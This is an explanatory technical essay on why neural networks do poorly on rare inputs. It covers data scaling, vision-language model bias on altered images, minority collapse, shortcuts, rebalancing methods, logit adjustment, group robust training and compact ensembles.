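Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how accuracy depends on the number of examples in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They studied CLIP models, which learn from web images paired with captions and can then sort images into categories named in words. For each of 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections, they counted the training pairs in which both the image and the caption contained the concept.

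In training sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

where *n* is the number of examples of the concept. The trend survived when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

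Consider a concept with 100 examples, and suppose for illustration that accuracy on it is 30% and *b* is 10 points:

| Examples | Accuracy | Extra examples for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |

Reaching 80% would take 10 million examples. A different slope would change the accuracies, but each further gain of the same size would still take ten times as many examples in total. The straight line describes averages over many concepts, so a single distinctive object may need far fewer examples.

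If engineers can collect images of a rare concept alone, they need relatively few to improve accuracy on it. For a concept with 100 images, 900 more would raise accuracy as much as 9 million more would for a concept that already has a million. If they instead gather more of the web, a concept that appears 100 times in 400 million pairs will reach 1,000 only when the collection reaches 4 billion. Every common concept will also have ten times as many examples by then and will gain the same 10 points, so the gap will start to close only as accuracy on common concepts approaches 100%. Switching to another source of web data would not help much either, because concept frequencies in four training sets gathered in quite different ways had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 with each other.

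Udandarao and colleagues also tested 40 CLIP models on 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the tropical kingbird. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, which suggests that scale was narrowing the gap.

### When common examples get in the way

Vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) have since taken over much of this work. They have a weakness that a shortage of examples only partly explains.

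In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five leading models of the time to count features such as the legs or stripes. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered pictures their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version. On animals' legs it averaged 2.12%. The overall average is raised by yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing scores about 50%. Without those questions it is about 11%.

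The models gave such consistent wrong answers about five-legged dogs because four-legged dogs are so common in training data. Five-legged dogs are scarce there, but adding ordinary photographs of dogs would not correct the errors. In the two families of openly available models that Vo and colleagues compared by size, the larger models tended to do worse. The errors did not come mainly from the vision encoders, which turn an image into numbers for the language model. A simple classifier trained on the encoders' output got leg counts right 95.26% of the time. Removing the background from the pictures raised the models' average accuracy to 38.14%, probably because it made the familiar subject less recognisable. The tree-hauling truck may be a similar case, since a network has seen many trees but hardly any moving down a road.

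Scores on this test have risen quickly. ByteDance's *Seed2.0* page lists 80.6 for the April 2026 version of Seed2.0 Lite, 73.5 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. ByteDance does not describe its test set-up, so the comparison with 17.05% is rough, but set-up alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise. Scores vary widely among models of the same period, which suggests that training methods matter as well as size. Some developers may also have added altered images to their training data after the test came out. That would support the view that models lack examples, but it would make a high score weaker evidence about alterations nobody has thought of yet.

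Models still do poorly on *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a newer test with fresh images. It has 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, most with only a few parts to count. With reasoning switched off, 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered ones. In about 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the familiar count. They did especially badly when a part was missing, giving the familiar count for about two-thirds of those pictures, compared with 22 to 36% of pictures with a part added.

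Accuracy on the altered pictures rose with model size in every open family except Gemma-3. The best of these models, Gemma-4-31B, still reached only 64.6%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest score on the normal pictures, got 47.5% on the altered ones.

The effect also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) counted correctly in 93.2% of original images and 15.1% of altered ones. On industrial images, it was more accurate on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%). Strong expectations seem to cause the errors on altered images, and a model may have much weaker expectations about a machine part than about a dog.

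### Errors on easy inputs

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 short questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are not rare inputs, and people find them easy, getting about 91% of the base questions right, typically in about a minute. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often such errors happen in use.

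The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts at a question, four at each of four versions, had to be right. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models. The largest groups were misjudged positions and directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Only 8% of the wrong answers came from solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise, the errors here most similar to miscounting a five-legged dog's legs.

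A shortage of examples does not explain these errors well. A model that had never learned to count mugs should fail on all four versions of the question. But among the 12 best models, 61 to 85% of question families with any failure had failures on only one version. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version and rarely on the other three, so that version was probably hard for some reason unrelated to the rarity of the task.

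### The cost of covering the tail

The main objection to relying on data and scale is that each step further into the tail costs more and helps with fewer inputs. Whether that is true depends on how many kinds of input there are. Under the Zipf frequencies in Feldman's example, the share of new inputs that belong to a subgroup with no training example would be:

| Training examples | With 50,000 subgroups | With 5 million subgroups |
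|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 17% | 43% |
| 500,000 | 2.4% | 28% |
| 5 million | under 0.1% | 14% |

Ten times the data nearly solves the problem with 50,000 subgroups, but with 5 million, each tenfold increase removes only about 14 points, much like the pattern Udandarao and colleagues measured. Nobody knows how many subgroups a city street contains, but the number is probably large, given the long lists of odd objects in driving data.

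Collecting real examples of any one kind of rare input can also be impractically slow. If an obstacle appears once in 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 5 billion miles to record it 500 times. That is about 18 times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026.

Synthetic data is the strongest reply, because it can supply more examples without more driving. Cheng and colleagues needed 500 generated clips rather than billions of miles of driving. But someone must first know which kind of input is missing, and the generators also learned from long-tailed data. Udandarao and colleagues found that image generators of the time often drew rare objects wrongly, including the ocarina, a small wind instrument. When Vo and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. Generators have improved, and Alzahrani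 and colleagues got all the altered pictures they wanted from a newer one, though people had to check each pair and request replacements for the bad ones.

Another reply is retrieval, in which a system looks up similar cases in a searchable library for an unusual input instead of storing every rare example in its weights. One stored picture of a tree-hauling truck could then be enough, and adding another would not require retraining. But the search has to find the relevant example, usually with a network trained on the same long-tailed data, and the model has to use it. Vo and colleagues' results on the second point are discouraging. Showing the models examples of altered animals, such as five-legged pumas, did not improve their counting, and some models gave responses questioning whether the examples were valid.

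The newest response is that a model can reason through a scene absent from its training data. NVIDIA argues this for Alpamayo 2 Super, an openly available driving model with about 30 billion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. The model uses views from cameras all around the car to produce a planned path and a written explanation of its causes. NVIDIA says the larger size helps it generalise from sparse examples. It ranked first among nearly 40 models on LingoQA, a test of questions about driving scenes, 15.1 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23.2 ahead of GPT-4o. Both of those models are from 2025 or earlier, and NVIDIA gives no separate score for rare scenes.

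Reasoning has so far helped much less with perception than with problems stated in words or symbols. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of question families it got right on all 16 attempts rose by 42.4 points in mathematics and algorithms and by 3.1 points in vision. In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, switching on reasoning in four models raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points on average. Reasoning may well help a driving model predict what a truck will do next if the model has correctly seen it under the branches, but is less likely to help if the model has mistaken the truck for a tree.

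NVIDIA intends Alpamayo 2 Super mainly for data centres, where it can label driving footage and help train smaller models that run in the car. If Feldman and Zhang are right about compression, those smaller models could lose the most accuracy on the rare scenes that the large model is meant to handle.

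## The view that training for average accuracy neglects rare inputs

A shortage of examples cannot fully explain low accuracy on rare classes, because that accuracy can fall while the number of examples stays the same. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes. Some classes had only five or six training images each. Raising the number of images in the other classes a thousandfold lowered accuracy on these rare classes, in some cases to below the 10% that guessing would give.

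On this view, the training objective causes low accuracy on rare inputs. Rare classes do need examples, but a network trained to lower its average loss makes poor use of the ones it has. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network on ImageNet-LT, and it classified 7.7% of few-shot test images correctly. When they retrained only its final layer on the same images, giving every class equal weight, the figure rose to 27.0%.

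### How common classes crowd out rare ones

The final layer of a classifier has one list of weights for each class. It multiplies the list by the *features*, the numbers that earlier layers compute from the image, and adds up the products to get the class's score. Under the cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss on image *i* with respect to the score of class *k* is

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_k} = p_k - y_k$$

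where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Each training image therefore pushes its own class's score up and every other class's score down, in proportion to the probability that the network gave that class. The smallest classes in ImageNet-LT have 5 of the 115,846 training images. In one pass through the data, such a class gets 5 pushes up and 115,841 pushes down, most of them tiny.

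Many networks also add a constant to each class's score. Training leaves this constant alone only once the pushes cancel, which happens when the average probability of the class over the training images equals its share of them, here about 0.004%. The network has then learned a *prior*, an expectation about the class that applies before any evidence from the image. Bayes's rule gives its effect:

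$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid k)\,P(k)}{\sum_j P(x \mid j)\,P(j)}$$

If a common class outnumbers a rare one by 99 to 1, a classifier that aims to be right as often as possible should choose the rare class only when the image is more than 99 times as probable under that class as under the common one. An image that is 50 times as probable under the rare class should still get the common label, because the common class has a probability of 99/149, or 66%. That label is the wrong choice if overlooking a tree-hauling truck does much more harm than a false alarm, or if the rare class appears more often in use than it did in training.

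In extreme cases the network cannot distinguish rare classes from each other. Fang and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which only the final layer is realistic. The features of each training image can take any values, within a limit on their average size. The final layer's weights have a similar limit. These limits stand in for weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. As the common classes grow relative to the rare ones, the rare classes' lists of weights become more similar, because the average loss falls further when the network uses its limited weights to separate the common classes. Once the ratio of common to rare class sizes passes a threshold, the lists become identical, and the network gives all the rare classes equal probabilities for any input. They call this *minority collapse*.

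They proved that the rare classes' weights converge as the ratio goes to infinity, and found the finite threshold by solving the model numerically. Real networks behaved as predicted. In a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on seven common and three rare CIFAR-10 classes, the collapse was complete at a ratio of 5,000 to 1. ImageNet-LT's largest class is only 256 times the size of its smallest, so complete collapse may be unusual in practice. However, the threshold depends on the network and is lower with stronger weight decay. Collapse was also partial below the threshold, where the rare classes' weights were closer together than those of the common classes.

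### Shortcuts

Training to minimize average loss also favors features that work for most examples and fail on the rest. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, only 56 show a waterbird against a land background. A network that relied on the background alone would classify about 95% of the training images correctly, so learning what the birds look like could correct its answers on only the remaining 5%.

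One might expect such a network never to learn about birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found otherwise. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or all of the images. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey:

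| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds could recognise the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. It had learned the right features, but its final layer gave too much weight to the wrong ones. These networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without this pretraining. They joined an easy picture of a digit to a harder picture that determined the label. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks relied only on the digit and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. In most versions of the task, a simple classifier trained on the networks'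 features could still recover the correct label with high accuracy. This worked less well when the digit predicted the label perfectly in training and the harder picture was a colour photograph, which is much harder to learn than a digit.

Shortcuts in medicine can be harder to spot. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues studied *hidden stratification*, in which a labelled class contains important subgroups that no label records. One of their examples was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. In a large public collection of chest X-rays, most of the patients labelled with pneumothorax already had a drain. A classifier trained on the collection had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. (AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the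 condition than to a random image without it, so guessing gets 0.5.) The classifier did worse on the untreated patients, who lacked this visual cue and most needed a diagnosis. Giving equal weight to every diagnosis would not fix this, because both groups have the same diagnosis.

Networks also do not fully transfer what they learn about common classes to rare ones. An *invariance* is a learned insensitivity to changes that do not affect the label, such as different lighting. A network that has seen thousands of cars in sun and shade could in principle apply the same insensitivity to a truck that it has seen only in sun. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022) and found that networks were much less invariant on small classes than on large ones, even with techniques to balance the classes.

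*Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) reports a result consistent with this. Data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images, improved accuracy far more on rare classes than on common ones. We would expect this if the network had not already carried over the relevant invariances from common classes to rare ones. This mechanism partly supports the data view, because giving more weight to five photographs of trucks in sunlight does not show the network a truck in the shade.

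### Resampling and reweighting

The oldest remedies make rare examples count for more. In *resampling*, the training procedure draws images from class *j* with probability

$$p_j = \frac{n_j^q}{\sum_i n_i^q}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of training images in the class. With *q* = 1 every image is equally likely, with *q* = 0 every class is, and *q* = ½ is a compromise. For 990 common images and 10 rare ones, the rare class supplies 1% of the draws at *q* = 1, 9% at *q* = ½ and 50% at *q* = 0.

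Kang and colleagues compared these settings on ImageNet-LT, training the whole network each time. Few-shot accuracy rose from 7.7% with natural sampling to 15.5% with equal sampling and 17.0% with the compromise between them. Many-shot accuracy fell from 65.9% with natural sampling to 61.8% with equal sampling and 64.3% with the compromise. Shifting gradually from natural to equal sampling during training gave the highest few-shot accuracy, 19.4%.

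Sampling every class equally often repeats the few images in rare classes many times. In training equivalent to 90 passes through ImageNet-LT, the network would see each image of a five-image class about 2,000 times, and each image of the largest class about 8 times. It can easily memorise such a small set without learning much about the class. Fang and colleagues also found that moderate repetition worked best. When common classes had 1,000 times as many images as rare ones, repeating the rare images raised one network's accuracy on rare FashionMNIST classes from 20.3% to 57.2%, but another's only from 5.5% to 8.1%. Repeating them 1,000 times, which would have balanced the classes exactly, never worked best.

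*Reweighting* leaves the sampling alone and multiplies the loss on each image by a weight, usually the inverse of the class's share of the data:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\pi_{y_i}} L_i$$

Here $\pi_{y_i}$ is the share of images in image *i*'s class. With 990 common and 10 rare images, each rare image counts 99 times as much as a common one, so a change that slightly helps every common image but badly hurts every rare one no longer lowers the total.

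Giving rare images more weight in the loss works only while fitting them conflicts with fitting common ones. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) point out in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that a network with zero loss on every training image has zero loss however the images are weighted. Large networks come close to zero training loss. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues confirmed that ordinary training easily fits all the images in an imbalanced training set, including the rare ones. The simplest version of the view, that the network sacrifices rare training images to get common ones right, is therefore false for many large networks, whose errors occur on new images.

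### Logit adjustment

Another remedy corrects the prior directly. Menon and colleagues subtract the logarithm of each class's training share from its score, or *logit*, and choose the class with the highest result:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \left(s_k - \tau \log \pi_k\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. If the network's probabilities are accurate, this picks the class under which the image is most likely, regardless of how common the class is. That choice minimises the *balanced error*, the average of the error rates of the individual classes.

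Suppose 99% of a detector's training examples were cars and 1% were tree-hauling trucks, and a new image gets scores of 3.0 for "car" and 0.5 for "truck". The softmax probabilities are 92% and 8%. Subtracting the logarithm of each class's share of the training examples raises the car's score by 0.01 to 3.01 and the truck's by 4.61 to 5.11. The answer changes to "truck", with an adjusted probability of 89%, because such an image is about eight times as likely among trucks as among cars.

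Whether the new answer is better depends on where the system will operate. If trucks are still 1% of the images it receives, the original 8% was correct, and about 12 of every 13 images with these scores show cars. Among these images, the adjustment then produces 12 false alarms for each truck it catches, which is worthwhile only if missing a truck is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

The same correction can go into the training loss:

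$$L_i = -\log \frac{\pi_{y_i} e^{s_{y_i}}}{\sum_j \pi_j e^{s_j}}$$

This method, called balanced softmax, includes the class shares in the formula, so the scores do not have to reflect them, and the system uses the raw scores after training. On ImageNet-LT, Menon and colleagues reported a balanced error of 53.1% with ordinary training, 49.7% with the correction added after training and 48.9% with the corrected loss. On iNaturalist 2018, a naturally long-tailed collection of photographs of 8,142 species, the errors were 38.7%, 34.0% and 33.6%, respectively.

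These gains still leave most of the error in place. Logit adjustment assumes that the images in each class have the same distribution in training and in use, so that only the class frequencies need correcting. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this assumption fails for rare classes, whose few training images poorly represent the variety of new ones. Correcting the class frequencies does not give the network the information missing from those images.

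### Retraining only the final layer

If the features are good and the final layer is biased, replacing the final layer should be enough. Kang and colleagues trained a network normally, then froze everything except the final layer and trained a new final layer, sampling all classes equally. On ImageNet-LT, this gave 61.5% accuracy on many-shot classes and 27.0% on few-shot classes. Retraining the entire network in the second stage was worse on both, at 55.4% and 24.5%. Natural sampling, which most earlier researchers had tried to improve on, also produced the best features overall.

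Terven and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2026. They trained a network with balanced softmax, then retrained its final layer on batches in which every class had an equal chance of appearing. On ImageNet-LT the second stage took 2.8 hours, less than a tenth of the time of the first. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training on ImageNet-LT | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | Overall |
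|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 47.0% | 22.4% | 46.0% |
| Ordinary, final layer retrained | 65.2% | 50.5% | 32.5% | 49.4% |
| Balanced softmax | 63.6% | 51.4% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| Balanced softmax, final layer retrained | 54.5% | 48.5% | 45.1% | 49.4% |

The overall figures match the plain averages of the three groups, which suggests that each group holds about a third of the classes. If so, "rare" covers far more classes than the usual 136, and the rare-class figures are not comparable with Kang and colleagues'. Comparisons within the table are still fair. Retraining alone narrowed the gap between common and rare classes from 46.4 points to 32.7. Balanced softmax narrowed it to 25.4 and gave the best overall score. The last step in the table gained 6.9 points on rare classes but lost 9.1 on common ones.

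Kirichenko and colleagues used the same method against shortcuts. They retrained the final layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut did not predict the label, such as one with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. They reported that, on the standard tests, this matched or beat methods requiring much more computation. It may work less well on realistic data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but left the classifiers susceptible to shortcuts.

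### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* changes the objective most directly. Instead of the average loss over all images, training lowers the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} L_i(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $n_g$ for the number of training images in group *g*. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on Waterbirds. The average below weights the groups as in the training data, so it mostly reflects the two common groups:

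| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group robust | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group robust, strong weight decay | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group robust, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

In the first two rows, both networks fitted every training image, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce. Group robust training still helped on Waterbirds, but made no difference on the CelebA portraits, where worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either method. Strong weight decay and early stopping prevent a perfect fit, which makes the choice of objective matter much more. With strong weight decay, ordinary training got 97.6% of the Waterbirds training images right but only 35.7% of those in the worst group, while group robust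 training got 97.5% of the worst group right. On CelebA, also with strong weight decay, group robust training raised worst-group test accuracy from 37.8% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 93.5%.

This is the clearest demonstration that training for average accuracy can sacrifice accuracy on rare inputs. It also shows that we should expect this when a network cannot fit everything. The small members of a compact ensemble may well have this limitation, in which case the training objective would matter more for them than for one large network.

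Even with strong weight decay, the group robust network was 15.4 points less accurate on new images than on training images in the smallest Waterbirds group. The gap was 1.0 point in the largest group. A better objective cannot close the gap in the smallest group when that group has only 56 images. The study therefore proposed a further correction that adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where *C* is a constant that the developer tunes, so that training gives small groups more weight.

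### The price of rare accuracy

Most of these remedies raise accuracy on rare classes but lower it on common ones, and developers can easily overcorrect. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), adding equal sampling to logit adjustment on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 raised few-shot accuracy from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered many-shot accuracy from 62.4% to 48.7%. In Terven and colleagues' tests on Places-LT, a long-tailed set of photographs of places, the retrained network was less accurate on common classes (26.2%) than on rare ones (28.4%), yet it had the highest overall score on the balanced test set. In a deployment where common classes make up most of the inputs, it would make more mistakes than the original network.

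The size of the trade-off varies by method. Balanced softmax gained 15.8 points on Terven and colleagues' rare classes and lost 5.3 on the common ones, a much better ratio than the final retraining step achieved. On Waterbirds, group robust training with strong weight decay raised worst-group accuracy by 24.6 points over standard training and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points. In most safety applications, a sensible developer would accept the first gains on rare inputs but think harder about the last few points. Some researchers try to avoid the trade-off by assigning different classes to different expert branches of a network, which is a form of ensemble.

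Group robust training also requires a group label for every training image. Retraining the final layer requires labels for only a small set, but developers still have to know which shortcut to look for. Class frequencies are easy to count, whereas nobody had recorded which pneumothorax patients had chest drains. These methods are therefore best suited to rare inputs that developers already know about, and offer little protection against those they did not think to label, such as a truck hauling trees.

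### A well-tuned baseline

Some of the reported gains may come from weak baselines. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned ordinary training for imbalanced data, using small batches, strong augmentation and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. They then trained each competing method with the same settings. On CIFAR-100, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest and a balanced test set, the results were:

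| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, tuned | 47.7% |
| Reweighting | 42.1% |
| Resampling | 42.8% |
| MiSLAS, a two-stage method | 47.3% |
| Best combination tested | 48.9% |

Reweighting and resampling scored about five points lower than ordinary training on a test set that counts every class equally, which is the measure they are meant to improve. They also did slightly worse on skin-cancer images, eye scans and satellite photographs. A method's result on CIFAR-10 hardly predicted its result on those three collections (correlations between 0.03 and 0.19), so even a large gain on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that a method will help in a real application.

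The study is a serious objection to crude rebalancing, but it doesn't refute the objective view. Its comparison did not include logit adjustment or group robust training, and its best combination also treats rare classes differently, for example by training the network to keep a wider margin around their images. That combination cut error on the 20 smallest CIFAR-100 classes by 5.4% to 6.8% compared with other methods. In Terven and colleagues' 2026 results, balanced softmax beat ordinary training, but their ordinary network scored only 37.3% on CIFAR-100 at the same imbalance, and their best method scored 41.1%. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used a much larger network, which accounts for some of the difference between the two papers' scores. The gains may not be as large over a tuned baseline.

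Class frequency may also be the wrong thing to correct for. In *Beyond Static Costs*, Shinde, Shrey and colleagues (2026) noticed that their network did worse on "dog" and "cat" than on "airplane", sometimes even when the classes had similar numbers of training images. Their loss adds a penalty for predicting a class too often. The penalty changes during training and is larger for classes the network recognises confidently than for those it is unsure about. They report better accuracy than other methods that only change the loss. Their approach is consistent with the evidence that rare classes are not always hard, but a method that focuses on hard classes could raise overall accuracy without helping rare ones.

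### What pretrained models have changed

Developers now often start from a model pretrained on a huge collection of images, which weakens the case for special training objectives. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that pretraining improved accuracy far more on severely imbalanced data than on balanced data, and that larger pretraining collections helped more. Without pretraining, accuracy on the rare classes of an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100 peaked at about 20 million parameters and then declined, apparently because larger networks overfitted the few rare images. A pretrained model needs to learn much less from those images. However, retraining too many of its weights on long-tailed data hurts performance, according to *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*.

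By 2026, specialists treated pretrained models as a separate class of competing method. Shinde and colleagues list LIFT, which is based on a pretrained model, among the most accurate methods, but say that comparing it directly with their own loss function would be unequal. Terven and colleagues tested only conventional networks and warn that retraining the final layer may help more or less with pretrained features. The gains in their table therefore don't show what a developer would gain by applying the same remedy to a large pretrained model.

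Pretrained models still follow learned priors, as when a vision-language model reports four legs on a five-legged dog. Logit adjustment is hard to apply here because it requires the share of each class in the training data, and few developers know how often five-legged dogs appear in a web-scale collection. A model that answers in words also has no single score for "five-legged dog" to adjust.

The idea that networks learn more than they use has held up better. The vision encoders that Vo and colleagues examined had captured the number of legs, although the full models almost always miscounted them. Kirichenko and colleagues had found the same pattern in Waterbirds, where the useful features were present but a later stage did not rely on them.

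## The view that compact ensembles do better on rare inputs

Even with a better training objective, a rare class has only a handful of images, and what a network learns from them depends partly on chance. Its random starting weights and the order of the training images may affect whether it classifies a truck carrying a tree as a truck or as a tree. Advocates of ensembles therefore recommend training several networks and averaging their answers. They expect the networks to agree on common inputs, which have thousands of training examples, and to disagree most on rare ones, so that averaging removes the most chance error there. A compact ensemble is supposed to do this with about as much computation as one network.

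### What averaging can cancel

Suppose five networks must choose between "truck" and "tree" and make mistakes independently. If each is right 98% of the time on a common kind of image, a majority vote is right 99.99% of the time, a gain of 2 points. If each is right 60% of the time on a rare kind, the vote is right 68% of the time, a gain of 8 points. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever answer the networks give most often, so it helps on rare inputs only if that answer is usually correct.

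Wang, Lian and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tailed Recognition by Routing Diverse Distribution-Aware Experts*, measured bias and variance on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100. They trained 20 networks, each on a different random sample, and found the most frequent answer for each test image. They define *bias* as the share of images for which that answer is wrong, and *variance* as the average share of networks that give a different answer. With ordinary training, variance was 0.35 on many-shot classes and 0.57 on few-shot ones, so the networks disagreed more about rare classes. But bias was also higher on few-shot classes, at 0.94 compared with 0.28 on many-shot ones.

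One minus the bias is the accuracy of a vote among the 20 networks, so these figures also show how much voting would gain:

| Training | Many-shot, one network | Many-shot, vote of 20 | Few-shot, one network | Few-shot, vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3% | 72% | 6.3% | 6% |
| Wider margins for rare classes | 55.1% | 72% | 13.9% | 19% |
| Final layer retrained | 51.3% | 68% | 17.0% | 24% |

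With ordinary training, voting raises accuracy by about 15 points on common classes but does not improve it on rare ones. The networks disagreed a lot about rare images, but mostly about which wrong label to choose. Once training corrects some of the bias towards common classes, voting adds 5 to 7 points on rare ones, so averaging seems to supplement a better training objective rather than replace it. Even this gain may overstate the benefit of ensembles, because the 20 networks together had seen many more images than any single network.

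Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give another reason to expect networks to disagree where examples are few. A network can fit a small training set with small changes to its weights, so networks that start from different random weights stay different. They suggest this is why their compact ensemble gained 2.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, and only 0.6 on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000. However, the single network made many more errors on CIFAR-100, and the ensemble removed a smaller share of them, 9% compared with 13% on CIFAR-10. The argument also concerns training sets that are small as a whole. When a rare class is part of a large training set, the common classes move the weights far from where they started.

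Qian, Ying and colleagues' theorem on subsampled ensembles (NeurIPS 2025) does not strengthen this argument. Their method trains models on many random subsets of the data and chooses which model to keep by a vote among the subsets. This can make the chance of a badly trained model shrink exponentially as the data grows. But a model counts as badly trained only if its average loss over all inputs is far above the lowest possible. If one input in 100,000 shows a tree-hauling truck, a model that misses every such truck can still have almost the lowest possible average loss, so it would not count as badly trained.

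### Fitting several members into one network

The simplest compact ensemble consists of small separate networks. A layer that turns 512 numbers into 512 others has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights, so four full copies would have 1,048,576. If each member is half as wide, its layer has 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, and four members together have 262,144, the same number as the original. But each member is weaker than the full network. If Feldman and Zhang are right that compression interferes with memorising unusual examples, the members lose the most accuracy on rare inputs, and averaging has to make up that loss before the ensemble can do better than the full network on them.

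Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, place small members side by side inside one network. They use grouped convolutions, layers in which each group of outputs reads only its own group of inputs, so the members share no weights but a chip can run them all in a single pass. Compared with one standard network, the number of weights in a typical layer is

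$$\frac{\alpha^2}{M\gamma}$$

where *M* is the number of members, $\alpha$ is how many times wider the whole packed layer is than the original, and $\gamma$ is the number of further groups within each member. Four members with $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ have as many weights as one network, which is the half-width case above. Setting $\gamma = 2$ halves that number, and $\alpha = 4$ with $\gamma = 1$ gives an ordinary ensemble of four full networks.

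BatchEnsemble has members share most of their weights. All members use one weight matrix *W*, and member *i* has two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$, that rescale it:

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

The circle means multiplication entry by entry, so the weight between input *a* and output *b* is multiplied by the *a*-th number in $r_i$ and the *b*-th number in $s_i$. For the 512 by 512 layer, each member needs 1,024 extra numbers, so four members add 4,096 to the shared 262,144, an increase of 1.6%. In the image network that Wen and colleagues used, the total overhead was about 10%. A member can scale whole rows and columns of the shared matrix but cannot change one weight independently of the others, so members can differ in far fewer ways than separately trained networks can.

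*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) describes MIMO (multi-input multi-output), a network that receives several images at once and gives a separate answer for each. During training the images are unrelated, so the network has to develop separate internal paths, or subnetworks, for them. In use, the system puts the same image into every input and averages the answers. Only the first and last layers need extra weights. The subnetworks often disagreed, whereas several output layers attached to a single-input network gave nearly identical answers.

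The number of subnetworks that fit depends on the network. *Ex uno plures* (2021) reports that even three subnetworks can significantly reduce accuracy in the fairly small ResNet-18. It suggests that this is because the network has to learn that the stacked images are unrelated, which becomes harder as their number grows.

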